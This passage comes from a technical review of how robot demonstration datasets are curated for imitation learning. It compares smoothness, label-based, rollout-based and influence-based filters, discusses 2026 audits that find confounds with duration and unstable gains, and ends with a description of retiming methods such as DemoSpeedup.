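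$$L(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_s\|\pi_\theta(s)-\mu^*(s)\|^2}_{\text{policy error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_s\big[\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s)\big]}_{\text{conditional action variance}} .$$

We can derive it by adding and subtracting $\mu^*(s)$ inside the squared error and expanding. The cross term averages to zero because $\mu^*(s)$ is the mean. Training can reduce only the first term. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, sums the variance over the action's dimensions.

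Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the data comes from clean demonstrators with variance $\sigma_c^2$ and the rest from noisy ones with variance $\sigma_n^2$. If both groups aim at the same average action, the overall variance is $\alpha\sigma_c^2+(1-\alpha)\sigma_n^2$, and dropping the noisy group lowers it to $\sigma_c^2$. If their average actions differ by $\delta$, the overall variance increases by $\alpha(1-\alpha)\delta^2$.

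Filtering also leaves fewer examples. Kulkarni and colleagues approximate the error after keeping $k$ demonstrations of $T$ steps as

$$\mathcal E(k)\approx\bar\sigma^2(k)+\frac{C\,d}{kT},$$

where $\bar\sigma^2(k)$ is the variance of the remaining data, $d$ is the complexity of the policy and $C$ is a constant. Keeping fewer demonstrations shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, so the best $k$ may lie somewhere in between. They add that lower variance helps only if the remaining data still covers the states that the task needs.

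This formula measures how well a policy predicts the next recorded action, but a robot doesn't need to predict a demonstrator's tremor. Under squared error, the best policy outputs the average action, however widely the recorded actions scatter. Noise does harm mainly by making that average harder to estimate. Suppose a single state has $N$ recorded actions, each equal to the same correct action plus an independent, zero-mean error. Half of the errors have variance 1 and half have variance $v$.

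| Method | Expected squared error of the estimate | $v=2$ | $v=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything equally | $(1+v)/2N$ | $1.5/N$ | $5/N$ |
| Keep only the clean half | $2/N$ | $2/N$ | $2/N$ |
| Weight by one over the variance | $2v/\big((1+v)N\big)$ | $1.33/N$ | $1.8/N$ |

Filtering beats using everything only if the noisy half has more than three times the variance of the clean half. Weighting beats both if the weights are right. The threshold of three is only a guide, because real errors are correlated across time steps and two groups rarely aim at exactly the same action. But it shows why filtering can do worse than using everything, even when the score correctly identifies the noisier demonstrators.

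Kulkarni and colleagues also argue that small errors compound, so the shortfall of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task, though they call this bound a motivation rather than a proof. They suggest that policies that predict 8 to 16 actions at once are more sensitive to inconsistent data, because the loss adds up the variance of every step in the chunk. But the loss also adds up the policy error of every step, so if both stay roughly constant over the chunk, their ratio is the same as for a single step.

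### A free choice also has variance

If half the demonstrators move the cup perfectly to the right-hand spot ($+1$) and half move it perfectly to the left ($-1$), the average action is 0 and every action lies exactly 1 away from it. The conditional action variance is therefore 1, even though the data contains no noise. Demonstrators who all aimed at a single spot with a standard deviation of 1 would produce the same variance.

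The identity for variance can separate the two sources if the recording includes the option $g$ that each person was aiming for:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s)=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s,g)\mid s\big]}_{\text{noise around the chosen option}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[a\mid s,g]\mid s\big)}_{\text{spread between options}} .$$

Suppose each person misses their target by a standard deviation of 0.2. The total variance is $0.04+1=1.04$. Making everyone perfectly steady would reduce it by 4 per cent. Dropping everyone who went right would reduce it by 96 per cent and leave all the unsteadiness. A filter judged by this variance would therefore score far better for deleting an option than for removing clumsy people.

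Fluency scores do not measure this variance, so a fluency filter removes an option only if that option tends to look less fluent, perhaps because one spot is harder to reach or because people stop before choosing it. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2025) shows how this can happen with scores that favour consistent data. The robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, by sliding it or by picking it up and putting it down. Two-thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. For the test, the team shifted the weight inside the bin, an invisible change that made sliding unreliable. The mutual-information score DemInf and a second score that penalises outliers both rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as lower quality. Policies trained on the data these scores selected kept sliding the bin.

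### Policies that can keep both options

Whether variance between options harms a policy depends on what the policy can represent. Squared-error cloning averages the two options. A single Gaussian is little better, because when fitted to the even split it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its most probable action is one that nobody took. Mixtures of Gaussians and diffusion policies can keep both options. A policy that divides the range of actions into bins can too, by giving half the probability to each of two bins. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion policies for this reason, along with ACT, a policy that predicts chunks of actions.

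The claim by Kulkarni and colleagues that a diffusion policy "can only denoise toward the conditional mean when demonstrations disagree" is true only in a limited sense. At each step, the network estimates the average clean action given the state and the current noisy action. For the even split, if the noisy action is $x$ and the noise has standard deviation $s$, that average is $\tanh(x/s^2)$. With $x=0.8$ and heavy noise ($s=3$), the estimate is 0.09, close to the overall mean. With the same $x$ and less noise ($s=0.3$), it is 1.00. Denoising therefore begins near the middle and ends at one of the two spots.

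The variance argument therefore fits plain squared-error cloning best, but none of Kulkarni and colleagues' filtering experiments used that method. They trained diffusion policies and, for retrieval, a policy with a mixture of five Gaussians. Their gains may well be real, but less averaging between options is unlikely to explain them.

A policy that can represent two options may still learn only one. Agia and colleagues also used a diffusion policy for the recycling bin. When trained on all the data, with its two-to-one ratio, the policy slid the bin every time and failed every test.

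### Gains reported for smoothness filters

Kulkarni and colleagues report improvements of 16 per cent on Transport, 20 per cent on a real pushing task and 5.6 per cent in retrieval. These are percentage-point gains, and the relative increases in success rate are 41, 29 and 14 per cent. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of policies trained on all the data with those of policies trained on only the smoothest part.

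| Task | Demonstrations kept | All data | TED | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, all operators | 50 of 300 | 39 | 46 | 55 |
| Transport, "better" pairs only | 25 of 50 | 42 | 36 | 54 |
| Square, all operators | 50 of 300 | 76 | 75 | 72 |
| Square, "better" only | 50 of 100 | 78 | 82 | 82 |
| Tool Hang, proficient human data | 100 of 200 | 63 | 58 | 71 |
| Push Block, real robot | 100 of 200 | 68 | 88 | 84 |
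| Pick and Place, real robot | 40 of 80 | 76 | 76 | 68 |

Neither score is better in every row, so a team that had to choose one in advance could not count on getting the higher of the two results each time. SAL beats the full data in five rows, and TED beats it in three. On Tool Hang and the smaller Transport set, TED makes the policy worse. Filtering does save training time. On Square, the policy trained on 50 demonstrations reached its 75 per cent after about 40,000 steps, while the policy trained on the full dataset needed about 450,000.

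In the Push Block result, one policy succeeded in 22 of 25 trials and the other in 17. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in six. The comparison with random selection is stronger evidence. Kulkarni and colleagues trained nine policies on random subsets of 50, 100 or 150 demonstrations. These policies succeeded in 44 to 68 per cent of trials, while the six trained on smooth subsets of the same sizes succeeded in 72 to 88 per cent. The ranking clearly contains useful information on this task, although a ranking by duration might contain it too.

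In the retrieval test, the average success rate over ten tasks rose from 40.6 to 46.2 per cent with TED and to 45.0 with SAL. One task, involving cream cheese and butter, accounts for 3.2 points of TED's 5.6-point gain. Its success rate rose from 16 to 48 per cent with TED but fell to 8 with SAL. Three of the other nine tasks got worse with TED.

Sojib and colleagues tested total spectral power on the Can and Square tasks from robomimic and on Layman2, a set of 300 demonstrations per task from 15 non-expert users. Each demonstration has a quality label from 1 (worse) to 3 (better). After they used total spectral power to drop half of the demonstrations, the remaining ones had average labels of 2.53 and 2.47 on the two robomimic tasks, and 2.67 and 2.64 on Layman2. The highest possible average is 2.67, and random selection gives 1.99.

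They then trained diffusion policies on the filtered halves, some from numerical states and some from camera images. Averaged over the four robomimic settings, success rose only from about 91 to 94 per cent. On Layman2, the data with the most trial and error, it rose from 25 to 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when they selected by the true labels. Ranking the demonstrations took 10 seconds, compared with five hours for DemInf. *CuraEval* (2026), which tested curation on mixed-skill robomimic data, found no curated set that reliably outperformed the full data.

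In the most realistic test, five older adults at a retirement facility taught a robot arm to open a microwave. They practised for half an hour with a 3D mouse and a virtual-reality controller, then each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, stopping when they felt tired or uncomfortable. Sojib and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a large pre-trained robot policy, separately for each person and ran each version 20 times.

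| Participant | All demonstrations | 60% kept by DemInf | 60% kept by spectral power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 35% | 15% | 40% |
| 5 | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| Mean | 15% | 27% | 38% |

Over all five participants, filtering gave 38 successes in 100 runs instead of 15. For participants 4 and 5 the gain is a single run. The filter compares each person only with themselves, so it can't penalise someone for being slower than the others. That makes it a fairer use of a fluency score than ranking a mixed group. But each person used two devices, and the filter may partly have been removing recordings from the slower device. Training on a random 60 per cent of the recordings would have shown how much of the gain came from the ranking.

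### Weights from labels and rankings

Other methods get their weights from human judgements of quality. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, call theirs "confidence", but the word refers to the labeller's judgement and not to how sure the demonstrator was. The confidence $r(s,a)$ is the probability that a recorded action came from an optimal policy. If $\alpha$ is the share of optimal pairs in the data, Bayes' rule gives

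$$p_{\text{opt}}(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{\alpha}\,p(s,a),$$

so weighting each pair by $r/\alpha$ makes mixed data behave like optimal data. With $\alpha=0.5$, a pair that is certainly optimal counts double, one with even odds counts once, and a certain mistake counts for nothing. People label only a small part of the data, and a classifier predicts the rest. The labellers need not be experts, since a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to produce it. Such a person could also give full marks to a cup placed in either spot, whether or not the demonstrator paused first.

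Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, point out that a cautious labeller might give the same demonstration a lower score than an optimistic one. Their method, CAIL, also calls its weights "confidence", but learns one for each state–action pair from a ranking of just 5 per cent of the demonstrations:

1. Take a trial training step on the data with the current weights.
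2. Check how well the resulting model reproduces the known ranking, and adjust the weights in the direction that would have improved it.
3. Go back and take the real training step with the new weights.

CAIL had the highest average return in all four tests, but its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant in only two, a simulated reaching task and a task in which a real robot arm moved a bottle past an obstacle. The weaker demonstrations came from partly trained programs or were deliberately bad, with detours and collisions, so the tests provide little evidence about human hesitation.

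*Learning to Discern* (Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents L2D, a method for filtering human demonstrations. L2D starts with demonstrations already labeled good, okay or bad, and trains a network to score short segments by comparing segments with different labels. The network also receives each segment's position in the task, so it can score the same movement differently early and late. L2D then counts how many segments of each new demonstration score as good, and keeps the demonstrations with the highest counts.

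On the Square task, Kuhar and colleagues trained L2D on three of the robomimic operators and used it to select 50 demonstrations from the other three. Of these, 39 were good, and a policy trained on all 50 succeeded 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random selection and 46 per cent for a perfect choice. With operators it had seen in training, L2D matched the perfect choice at 66 per cent, while ILEED, which uses no labels, reached 54 per cent. L2D gives low scores to jittering and waving, much as a smoothness score would, but only because it learned from labelled examples to associate them with poor demonstrations. It scores segments but drops whole demonstrations, which Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge can waste good parts.

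### Weights from the robot's own attempts

All of these methods judge demonstrations before the robot has tried anything. Chen and colleagues' method, Demo-SCORE, judges them by what happens when the robot imitates them. They train a policy on all the data, run it at several stages of training, and record which runs succeed. A small classifier $q$ learns to predict from a single state whether a run will succeed. A demonstration stays if its average prediction is high enough:

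$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}q(s_t)>\gamma ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the average prediction over the robot's own runs. A pause doesn't count against a demonstration in itself. It adds forty copies of one state to the average, which raises or lowers the score depending on whether runs through that state tend to succeed.

On six mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations of Square, the average success rate rose from 79.9 to 94.4 per cent, and ten runs per stage were enough to reach 92.0. Filtering by segment gave 93.4. Weighting demonstrations by how well the policy already predicted them gave 79.2, no better than the original 79.9. Success rates on four real-robot tasks rose by 15 to 40 points.

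The demonstrations that Demo-SCORE removed were not clumsy. The scripted ones contained no added noise, and every demonstration completed the task. In the real tasks, the filter tended to drop those that approached a strawberry from above or gripped a marker pen by the edge of its cap, because the robot often failed when it copied them. A smoothness score does not measure how often the robot fails when it copies a demonstration. Chen and colleagues warn that the filter can also narrow the range of states the policy is trained on, and they recommend using it only in the final stage of training.

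CUPID traces success and failure back to individual demonstrations. Agia and colleagues define the influence of a demonstration $\xi$ as

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb E_\tau\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is one of the robot's runs, $H$ is its length, and $R$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. $\Psi_a$ estimates how much more likely the policy would have been to take action $a'$ in state $s'$ if the recorded pair $(s,a)$ had counted for slightly more in training. A demonstration therefore gets a high score if it makes the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. The program filters by removing the $k$ demonstrations with the lowest scores, and it can also choose which new ones to add.

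With the recycling bin, CUPID traced the failed runs to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on its selections succeeded 84 to 88 per cent of the time. On robomimic, DemInf selected demonstrations with better labels, but CUPID's selections produced equally good or better policies. Combining influence with the score that penalises outliers worked best on robomimic and on a knot-tying task, where some demonstrations really were sloppy, but on the bin it brought the sliding back.

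The benefit of removing data depended on the task. About 15 per cent of the data was enough for Lift, while removing almost any demonstration of Square hurt performance. However, Kulkarni and colleagues lost only a point on Square when they trained on a sixth of the data. When Sojib and colleagues used CUPID to halve their datasets, average success fell from 58 to 53 per cent. Such results seem to depend on the training setup as well as the score.

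CUPID treats a free choice more neutrally than a variance score does. Suppose a policy places the cup on the left in 70 per cent of its runs and on the right in 30 per cent, and both always succeed. On average, the influences from the two kinds of run cancel, so neither group of demonstrations scores higher. With only 25 runs, as in the real-robot tests, a few extra placements on the left would favour the left-hand demonstrations by chance. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports that adding up influence over every recorded step, as CUPID does, makes the scores unstable.

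## Tests of whether smoothness scores pick the right demonstrations

A filter can improve a policy for reasons that have little to do with smoothness. For instance, it might mainly keep short recordings or recordings from one practised operator. Three audits from 2026, all single-author preprints, looked into this. Bassi tested SAL and TED, the two scores that Kulkarni and colleagues proposed, on robomimic recordings. Aarav Bedi carried out the other two, planting known defects in simulated demonstrations and checking which scores detected them. Each training result in the three audits averages only three to ten runs.

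Depending on the test, a demonstration counts as good if a skilled person gave it, if it completed the task, or if training on it improves the policy. A smoothness score can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

The audits use AUROC to measure how well a score separates good demonstrations from bad ones. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen good demonstration above a randomly chosen bad one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank bad demonstrations above good ones.

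### Skilled operators and short recordings

On robomimic's Can task, SAL identified skilled operators well, but no better than counting steps did. Bassi used SAL to separate the 100 demonstrations by "better" operators from the 100 by "worse" ones, and it reached an AUROC of 0.952. Preferring recordings with fewer steps reached 0.957. The correlation between SAL and the number of steps was 0.97, as expected, since SAL's formula adds to the score with every extra step.

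Bassi checked this in two ways. The first was to divide SAL by the number of steps, which removed almost all of its correlation with duration, and its AUROC fell to 0.582. The second was to compare only demonstrations of similar duration. The table shows the AUROC for all demonstrations and for the narrowest range of durations, on Can and a second task, Square.

| Score | Can: all (200) | Can: 140–175 steps (40) | Square: all (200) | Square: 200–240 steps (30) |
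|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | 0.952 | 0.628 | 0.898 | 0.480 |
| TED | 0.558 | 0.359 | 0.663 | 0.557 |
| Mean jerk | 0.584 | 0.896 | 0.431 | 0.896 |
| Path length | 0.783 | 0.429 | 0.931 | 0.887 |
| Number of steps | 0.957 | 0.485 | 0.936 | 0.407 |

Within the narrow ranges, the number of steps no longer identifies the better operators, and SAL does little or no better than guessing. Mean jerk, the crude measure that SAL and TED were meant to replace, becomes the best score on both tasks. Its improvement makes sense because slow movement has much less jerk, which gives slow, inexperienced operators an advantage over the full set. Comparing demonstrations of similar duration removes that advantage.

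The figure of 0.896 for jerk is uncertain, partly because the narrow range on Can contains only seven demonstrations by "worse" operators. These operators average 304 steps on this task, so the seven are exceptionally fast for them and may be jerky because they were rushed. Each tier also has only two operators, so one person's habit could be mistaken for a lack of skill. The wider ranges that Bassi tested support the general trend, with SAL falling and jerk mostly rising as the durations became more alike.

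Duration may not be a flaw in the test. Experienced people do finish sooner, so a score that follows duration finds them, and comparing only demonstrations of equal duration removes part of a real difference. But a curator can read the duration straight from the file, and Bassi's results suggest that SAL adds little to it on these two tasks.

The inexperienced operators' extra time may have gone partly to repeated grasps. In the Square data from *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026), the two "worse" operators had to grasp the nut again in 10 and 9 of their 50 demonstrations, compared with one each for the two "better" operators. Pauses separated the tiers less clearly. One "worse" operator had a pause rate of 5 per cent, the same as one of the "better" ones, and the other had a rate of 11 per cent. Much of what a duration ranking removes from this data may therefore be fumbled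 grasps rather than pauses for thought.

Total spectral power, the score that Sojib and colleagues proposed, is even closer to a measure of duration. *CuraEval*, a later study, ranked demonstrations by spectral power and by duration on three robomimic tasks and found rank correlations between 0.993 and 0.999. On the Square task, the best half by spectral power and the shortest half were the same 150 demonstrations.

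### Success when every recording is equally long

Every demonstration in the Can and Square sets succeeds, so operator tiers cannot show whether the scores distinguish success from failure. To test this, Bassi used another part of robomimic, which contains 3,900 machine-generated demonstrations of Can. Of these, 716 (18 per cent) succeed. All 3,900 last exactly 150 steps, so successes and failures cannot be told apart by duration.

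On this data, mean jerk had an AUROC of 0.706, SAL 0.454, path length 0.421 and TED 0.376. TED therefore ranked the failure above the success in about 62 per cent of pairs containing one of each.

Bassi explains the inversion by comparing a successful recording with a failed one. In the successful recording, the arm makes a large movement from about step 12 to step 96, as it descends and grasps the can. TED's smoothed copy can't match this movement closely, so the average gap between the copy and the original over these steps is 0.259.

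The failed recording has a similar gap for only the first 24 steps. After that, the arm stays at about the same height while the gripper repeatedly opens and closes without completing a placement. A smooth curve can follow an almost motionless arm very closely, so the gap stays below 0.014. The average gap over the whole recording is 0.042 for the failure and 0.144 for the success, which makes the failure look smoother.

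Jerk gives the opposite result. The successful arm moves far but changes its acceleration gradually, while the failing arm moves very little but abruptly. The failing arm's mean jerk was 124.1, compared with 71.6 for the successful arm. Over the whole set, failures averaged 112.8 and successes 85.7. The explanation for TED rests on fewer examples, because Bassi reports individual TED scores for only five recordings.

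A person who holds the cup over the shelf while choosing between two good spots would probably also get a favourable TED score, since pausing hardly affects it. The jerk result is less likely to apply to people. The failing machine kept moving its gripper, whereas a person who stops to think may hold still, which lowers mean jerk.

### What filtering did to the policies

Bassi then trained policies on the half of the machine-generated set that each score ranked best. Most tests used behaviour cloning with a mixture of five Gaussians, and a smaller set used a diffusion policy. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

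| Training data | Behaviour cloning (10 runs) | Diffusion policy (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only (716) | 89.2 | 54.4 |
| Unfiltered (1,950) | 38.0 | 12.0 |
| Random half (1,950) | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Lowest mean jerk (1,950) | 33.2 | 21.2 |
| Best SAL (1,950) | 33.2 | not tested |
| Shortest path (1,950) | 31.0 | not tested |
| Best TED (1,950) | 24.0 | 9.2 |

With behaviour cloning, choosing demonstrations by TED gave a success rate a third lower than choosing at random. This difference remained significant after Bassi corrected for the number of comparisons. Choosing by SAL or jerk did slightly worse than choosing at random, but chance could explain those differences.

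With the diffusion policy, TED again came last, but this time the difference was within the noise. Filtering by jerk, which had no clear effect earlier, nearly doubled the success rate, and this gain also remained significant after the correction. Whether the same filtered data appears to help can therefore depend on the policy trained on it.

If the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC implies that the half with the least jerk would be roughly 27 per cent successes, up from 18 per cent, and the half with the best TED roughly 13 per cent. That would explain why filtering by TED did harm, and why no filter worked nearly as well as training on successes alone. It doesn't explain why the higher share of successes in the low-jerk half helped only one of the two policies.

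Bassi doesn't have a confirmed explanation either. Too little training seems an unlikely cause, because the diffusion policies had stopped improving well before training ended. The cause may be that the recorded actions were displacements instead of target positions, which earlier research found to handicap diffusion policies. If so, the benefit of using jerk might depend as much on how the data represents actions as on the type of policy.

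The results also depend on the number of runs. An earlier version of the behaviour-cloning test used five runs per condition, and every filter appeared to do worse than both random selection and no filtering. When Bassi doubled the number of runs, that pattern no longer held for SAL and jerk. The evidence that jerk helps the diffusion policy still comes from five runs per condition.

### Shaky movements and wrong actions

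*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compared defects that disturb a movement with defects that put a wrong action at a key moment. A scripted controller produced clean demonstrations of a simple simulated pick-and-place task, and a program then damaged 40 per cent of them.

In one version, the program added shaky noise or a tremor, cut the demonstration short, or made the arm loop back on itself. In the other, it opened the gripper while the arm was carrying the object, so the object fell. Bedi then calculated the AUROC of seven scores, four of which appear in the table.

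| Score | What it looks at | Disturbed movement | Dropped object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Spectral arc length of the speed | 0.478 | 0.244 |
| Isolation forest | Unusual action statistics | 0.968 | 0.543 |
| Nearest neighbours | Similarity to other demonstrations, including their paths | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| Trajectory alignment | Agreement with the dataset's typical path | 0.528 | 0.762 |

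Surprisingly, the smoothness score was no better than chance at identifying the disturbed movements. When an object was dropped, the score ranked the defective demonstration higher in about three out of four pairs. Only the two scores that use the recorded path reliably detected the drops.

Random wobbles tend to average out when a policy learns from many demonstrations, but opening the gripper too early does not, because it is the same mistake each time.

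Bedi trained every policy on 150 demonstrations so that filtering would not change the amount of data. In the dropped-object test, the success rate was 62.7 per cent with clean data and 36.0 per cent with unfiltered data. Filtering by nearest neighbours raised the unfiltered rate to 48.0 per cent. Trajectory alignment detected the drops almost as well as nearest neighbours, but filtering with it gave a success rate of only 37.3 per cent. Filtering by smoothness gave the lowest rate, 27.3 per cent, which was worse than not filtering.

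This suggests that a score can detect defects without improving the policy. One reason is that a filter may also remove good demonstrations that the policy needs. The reverse happened in the disturbed-movement test, where smoothness could not detect the defects, but filtering by it gave a success rate of 70.0 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent for unfiltered data.

Chance may account for part of both mismatches. In each version of the test, the best reference policy was trained on 150 clean demonstrations. It succeeded 72.0 per cent of the time in one version and 62.7 per cent in the other, so a gap of nine points can evidently appear even without defective training data. Bedi ran each condition only three times. The apparent harm from smoothness in the dropped-object test is also about nine points, and Bedi treats it as a trend rather than a firm result. The design also partly explains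 why some scores failed, because Bedi chose one kind of defect that would show up in the action statistics and one that would not.

### A jump from 3.3 to 90 per cent

The second audit moved the dropped-object test to LIBERO, a simulator with realistic contact between objects. Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, used 80 demonstrations of a robot arm carrying a bowl to a plate. The arm dropped the bowl on the way in 64 of them, and the other 16 were clean.

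Duration can easily distort a test, as it did with this data. Successful demonstrations ended after about 325 steps, while failures ran to the 500-step limit. Duration therefore separated them perfectly, and four other scores also reached an AUROC of 1.000. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the AUROC for smoothness fell from 0.979 to 0.447, and that for the isolation forest fell from 1.000 to 0.440.

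Preferring short recordings can also rank failures above successes. Robomimic includes 200 demonstrations of the Can task that pair successes with failures, and the successes usually last longer. Bassi found that preferring shorter recordings on this set gave an AUROC of 0.194, where chance is 0.5. Whether a short recording suggests success depends partly on when the recording stops after a failure.

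After removing the effect of duration, Bedi kept the 60 demonstrations that each score ranked highest and trained policies on them three times.

| Training data | AUROC | Success (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only (16) | – | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness plus gripper timing (60) | 0.761 | 91.1 | 1.6 |
| Trajectory alignment (60) | 0.638 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness (60) | 0.447 | 63.3 | 30.7 |
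| Nearest neighbours (60) | 0.712 | 58.9 | 41.7 |
| Gripper timing (60) | 0.804 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
| Isolation forest (60) | 0.440 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Unfiltered (80) | – | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Gripper timing, which penalises demonstrations that open the gripper early, detected the defect best but produced one of the worst policies. Trajectory alignment produced a policy nearly as good as one trained on clean data, even though it detected the defect less well. Bedi concludes that detection accuracy does not predict how much a filter will help.

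The size of these filtered sets makes the result hard to interpret. Each contains 60 demonstrations, but only 16 clean ones exist, so at least 44 must be defective. Even a perfect ranking would only reduce the defective share from 80 to 73 per cent, and it is hard to see why such a small change would raise success from 3.3 to about 90 per cent. There might be a tipping point between the two mixtures, or training could be so unstable that small changes in the data have large, unpredictable effects.

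A policy trained on a random 60 of the 80 demonstrations would have helped decide between these explanations, but Bedi didn't include one. The large standard deviations suggest instability, as does the combined score in the second row, an equal mix of two scores that gave 63.3 and 13.3 per cent on their own.

Some of the scores also relied on information that a real team would lack. Trajectory alignment and nearest neighbours compared each demonstration with ones already known to be clean, and Bedi designed gripper timing specifically for this defect. It is also uncertain whether detection and success are unrelated. The rank correlation over the seven scores was −0.14, but with so few scores the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7.

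A follow-up, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026), gives more evidence of instability. Bedi planted the same defect in three LIBERO tasks and trained five policies per condition. He tested a natural remedy, dividing each demonstration into phases such as approaching, grasping and lifting, and rating each phase with whichever score works best there. This did not produce the best filtered policy on any of the tasks.

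Bedi's explanation is that the defect occurs in only one phase, so averaging over four phases dilutes the one useful score with three irrelevant ones. This is plausible, but results varied enormously between runs. On the second task, the five policies trained with one score per demonstration succeeded 90, 3, 0, 97 and 100 per cent of the time. Policies trained on unfiltered data averaged 64.0 per cent on that task, compared with 10.7 and 13.3 per cent on the other two.

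The text of the follow-up doesn't always match its results, so the individual numbers are a better guide than the conclusions. Bedi writes that unfiltered training falls to single-digit success on every task, but none of those three averages supports this. Bedi also writes that no phase had the same best score on any two tasks, but the table of selected scores shows a repeat in all four phases.

### Pools that contain only successes

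Kulkarni and colleagues already answer part of this criticism, because they assume that a team has removed failed demonstrations before using their scores. Bassi's machine-generated failures and Bedi's dropped objects therefore test a use that Kulkarni and colleagues did not recommend. A team that can recognise failures should remove them first, as the 89.2 per cent for Bassi's successes-only policy shows.

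This answer does not cover the comparison of skilled and unskilled operators, in which every demonstration succeeded and SAL still followed duration. TED can also be defended on the grounds that Bassi tested a reimplementation, not the original code, although Bassi did check that the reimplementation broadly agreed with SAL on clean demonstrations by proficient people. The failures in the audit also came from a machine, and people may fail differently.

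The best evidence for TED in its intended setting comes from its developers, Kulkarni and colleagues. They divided the 100 "better" demonstrations of Square into halves by TED score. A policy trained on the smoother half succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for one trained on the other half. All of these demonstrations completed the task and came from the same tier, so neither failures nor differences between tiers can explain the gap. Differences in duration might still contribute, although Bassi found that TED is only weakly related to duration on Can.

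*CuraEval* is the closest thing to an independent test on successful human demonstrations, but it didn't include TED. Its researchers trained diffusion policies on subsets of the 300 Square demonstrations and compared them with policies trained on random subsets of the same size. Training on all 300 gave a success rate of 79.7 per cent.

| How the subset was chosen | 75 kept | 150 kept | 225 kept |
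|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Fewest steps | 63.0 | 76.5 | 80.4 |
| SAL | 63.3 | 75.8 | 80.7 |
| Total spectral power | 66.0 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| Mean squared jerk | not tested | 77.6 | 79.0 |

In this table, only two results were significantly better than random selection after correction for multiple comparisons: keeping half of the data by duration and keeping half by jerk. SAL gave almost the same results as duration at every size. No subset was significantly better than using all the data, though modest gains remain possible.

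Selecting demonstrations from skilled operators does not necessarily produce a better policy, as the smallest subsets show most clearly. Of the 75 shortest demonstrations, 60 came from "better" operators and only three from "worse" ones, but the policy trained on them was no better than one trained on a random 75. One likely reason is that short demonstrations contain less data. They averaged 159 steps, compared with 269 for the full set, so they provide about 40 per cent fewer examples than a typical random subset.

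When Bassi used all the "better" and "worse" demonstrations of Square, the "worse" operators scored slightly better on jerk. Yet in *CuraEval*, the half with the least jerk gave the best policy of any half. Low jerk tends to go with longer recordings on this task, so this half probably contained more recorded steps than the others. Comparing subsets with the same total number of steps would show how much of the benefit comes from smoothness.

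The evaluation method can matter as much as the choice of score. *CuraEval* first reports the best checkpoint from each training run, based on 50 attempts per checkpoint. By this measure, keeping only the 225 shortest demonstrations raised success from 76.7 to 86.7 per cent. It then reports only the final checkpoint of the same runs, tested with 200 attempts. By that measure, keeping the same 225 lowered success from 80.5 to 79.5 per cent. BC-RNN showed the same reversal, from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of one point.

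Picking the best checkpoint inflates results, and the amount of inflation can differ between conditions by chance. Bassi also reported the best checkpoint, but repeated the analysis with averages and reached nearly the same conclusions. Kulkarni and colleagues used the best checkpoint in their retrieval test, where TED's average gain was 5.6 points, smaller than the gain that disappeared when *CuraEval* changed its evaluation.

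## Changing the timing of a demonstration instead of discarding it

A filter that drops a slow demonstration also drops its path, which may have been good. Retiming instead keeps the path and replaces only the timing. The path is the sequence of positions the gripper passed through, and the timing $t(s)$ is the time at which it had covered a distance $s$. Two people who carry the cup along the same line to the same spot share a path, even if one of them waits for two seconds above the shelf.

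It is hard to decide which slow stretches of a demonstration the task needs. In *DFL-TORO*, Barekatain, Habibi and Voos (2023) leave that decision to the teacher. Their program takes one hand-guided demonstration and computes the fastest timing that the robot's joints allow. The teacher then slows down the parts that need care. This suits a factory that teaches one task at a time, but nobody can review tens of thousands of recordings this way. Other methods therefore infer from the data where the robot needs to move slowly.

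### Speeding up where actions vary

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *DemoSpeedup*, start from the idea that people act consistently where a task needs precision and more freely where it doesn't. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations at their original speed. It has to be a type that can produce different actions in the same state, such as a diffusion policy or ACT.
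2. At each recorded moment, draw many actions from this policy and estimate their entropy, which is high when the actions are spread out.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to group low-entropy moments into "precision" segments, and label everything else "casual".
4. Keep every second action in the precision segments and every fourth in the casual ones. (These are the usual settings, which a person chooses for each task.)
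5. Train a new policy on the shortened data and run it at the original control rate, so that the robot moves faster.

Skipping frames in step four would normally discard most of the camera images, so Guo and colleagues make several copies of each segment and start skipping at a different frame in each one. This keeps every image in the data. Without the copies, ACT's average success on two simulated tasks fell from 56 to 29 per cent.

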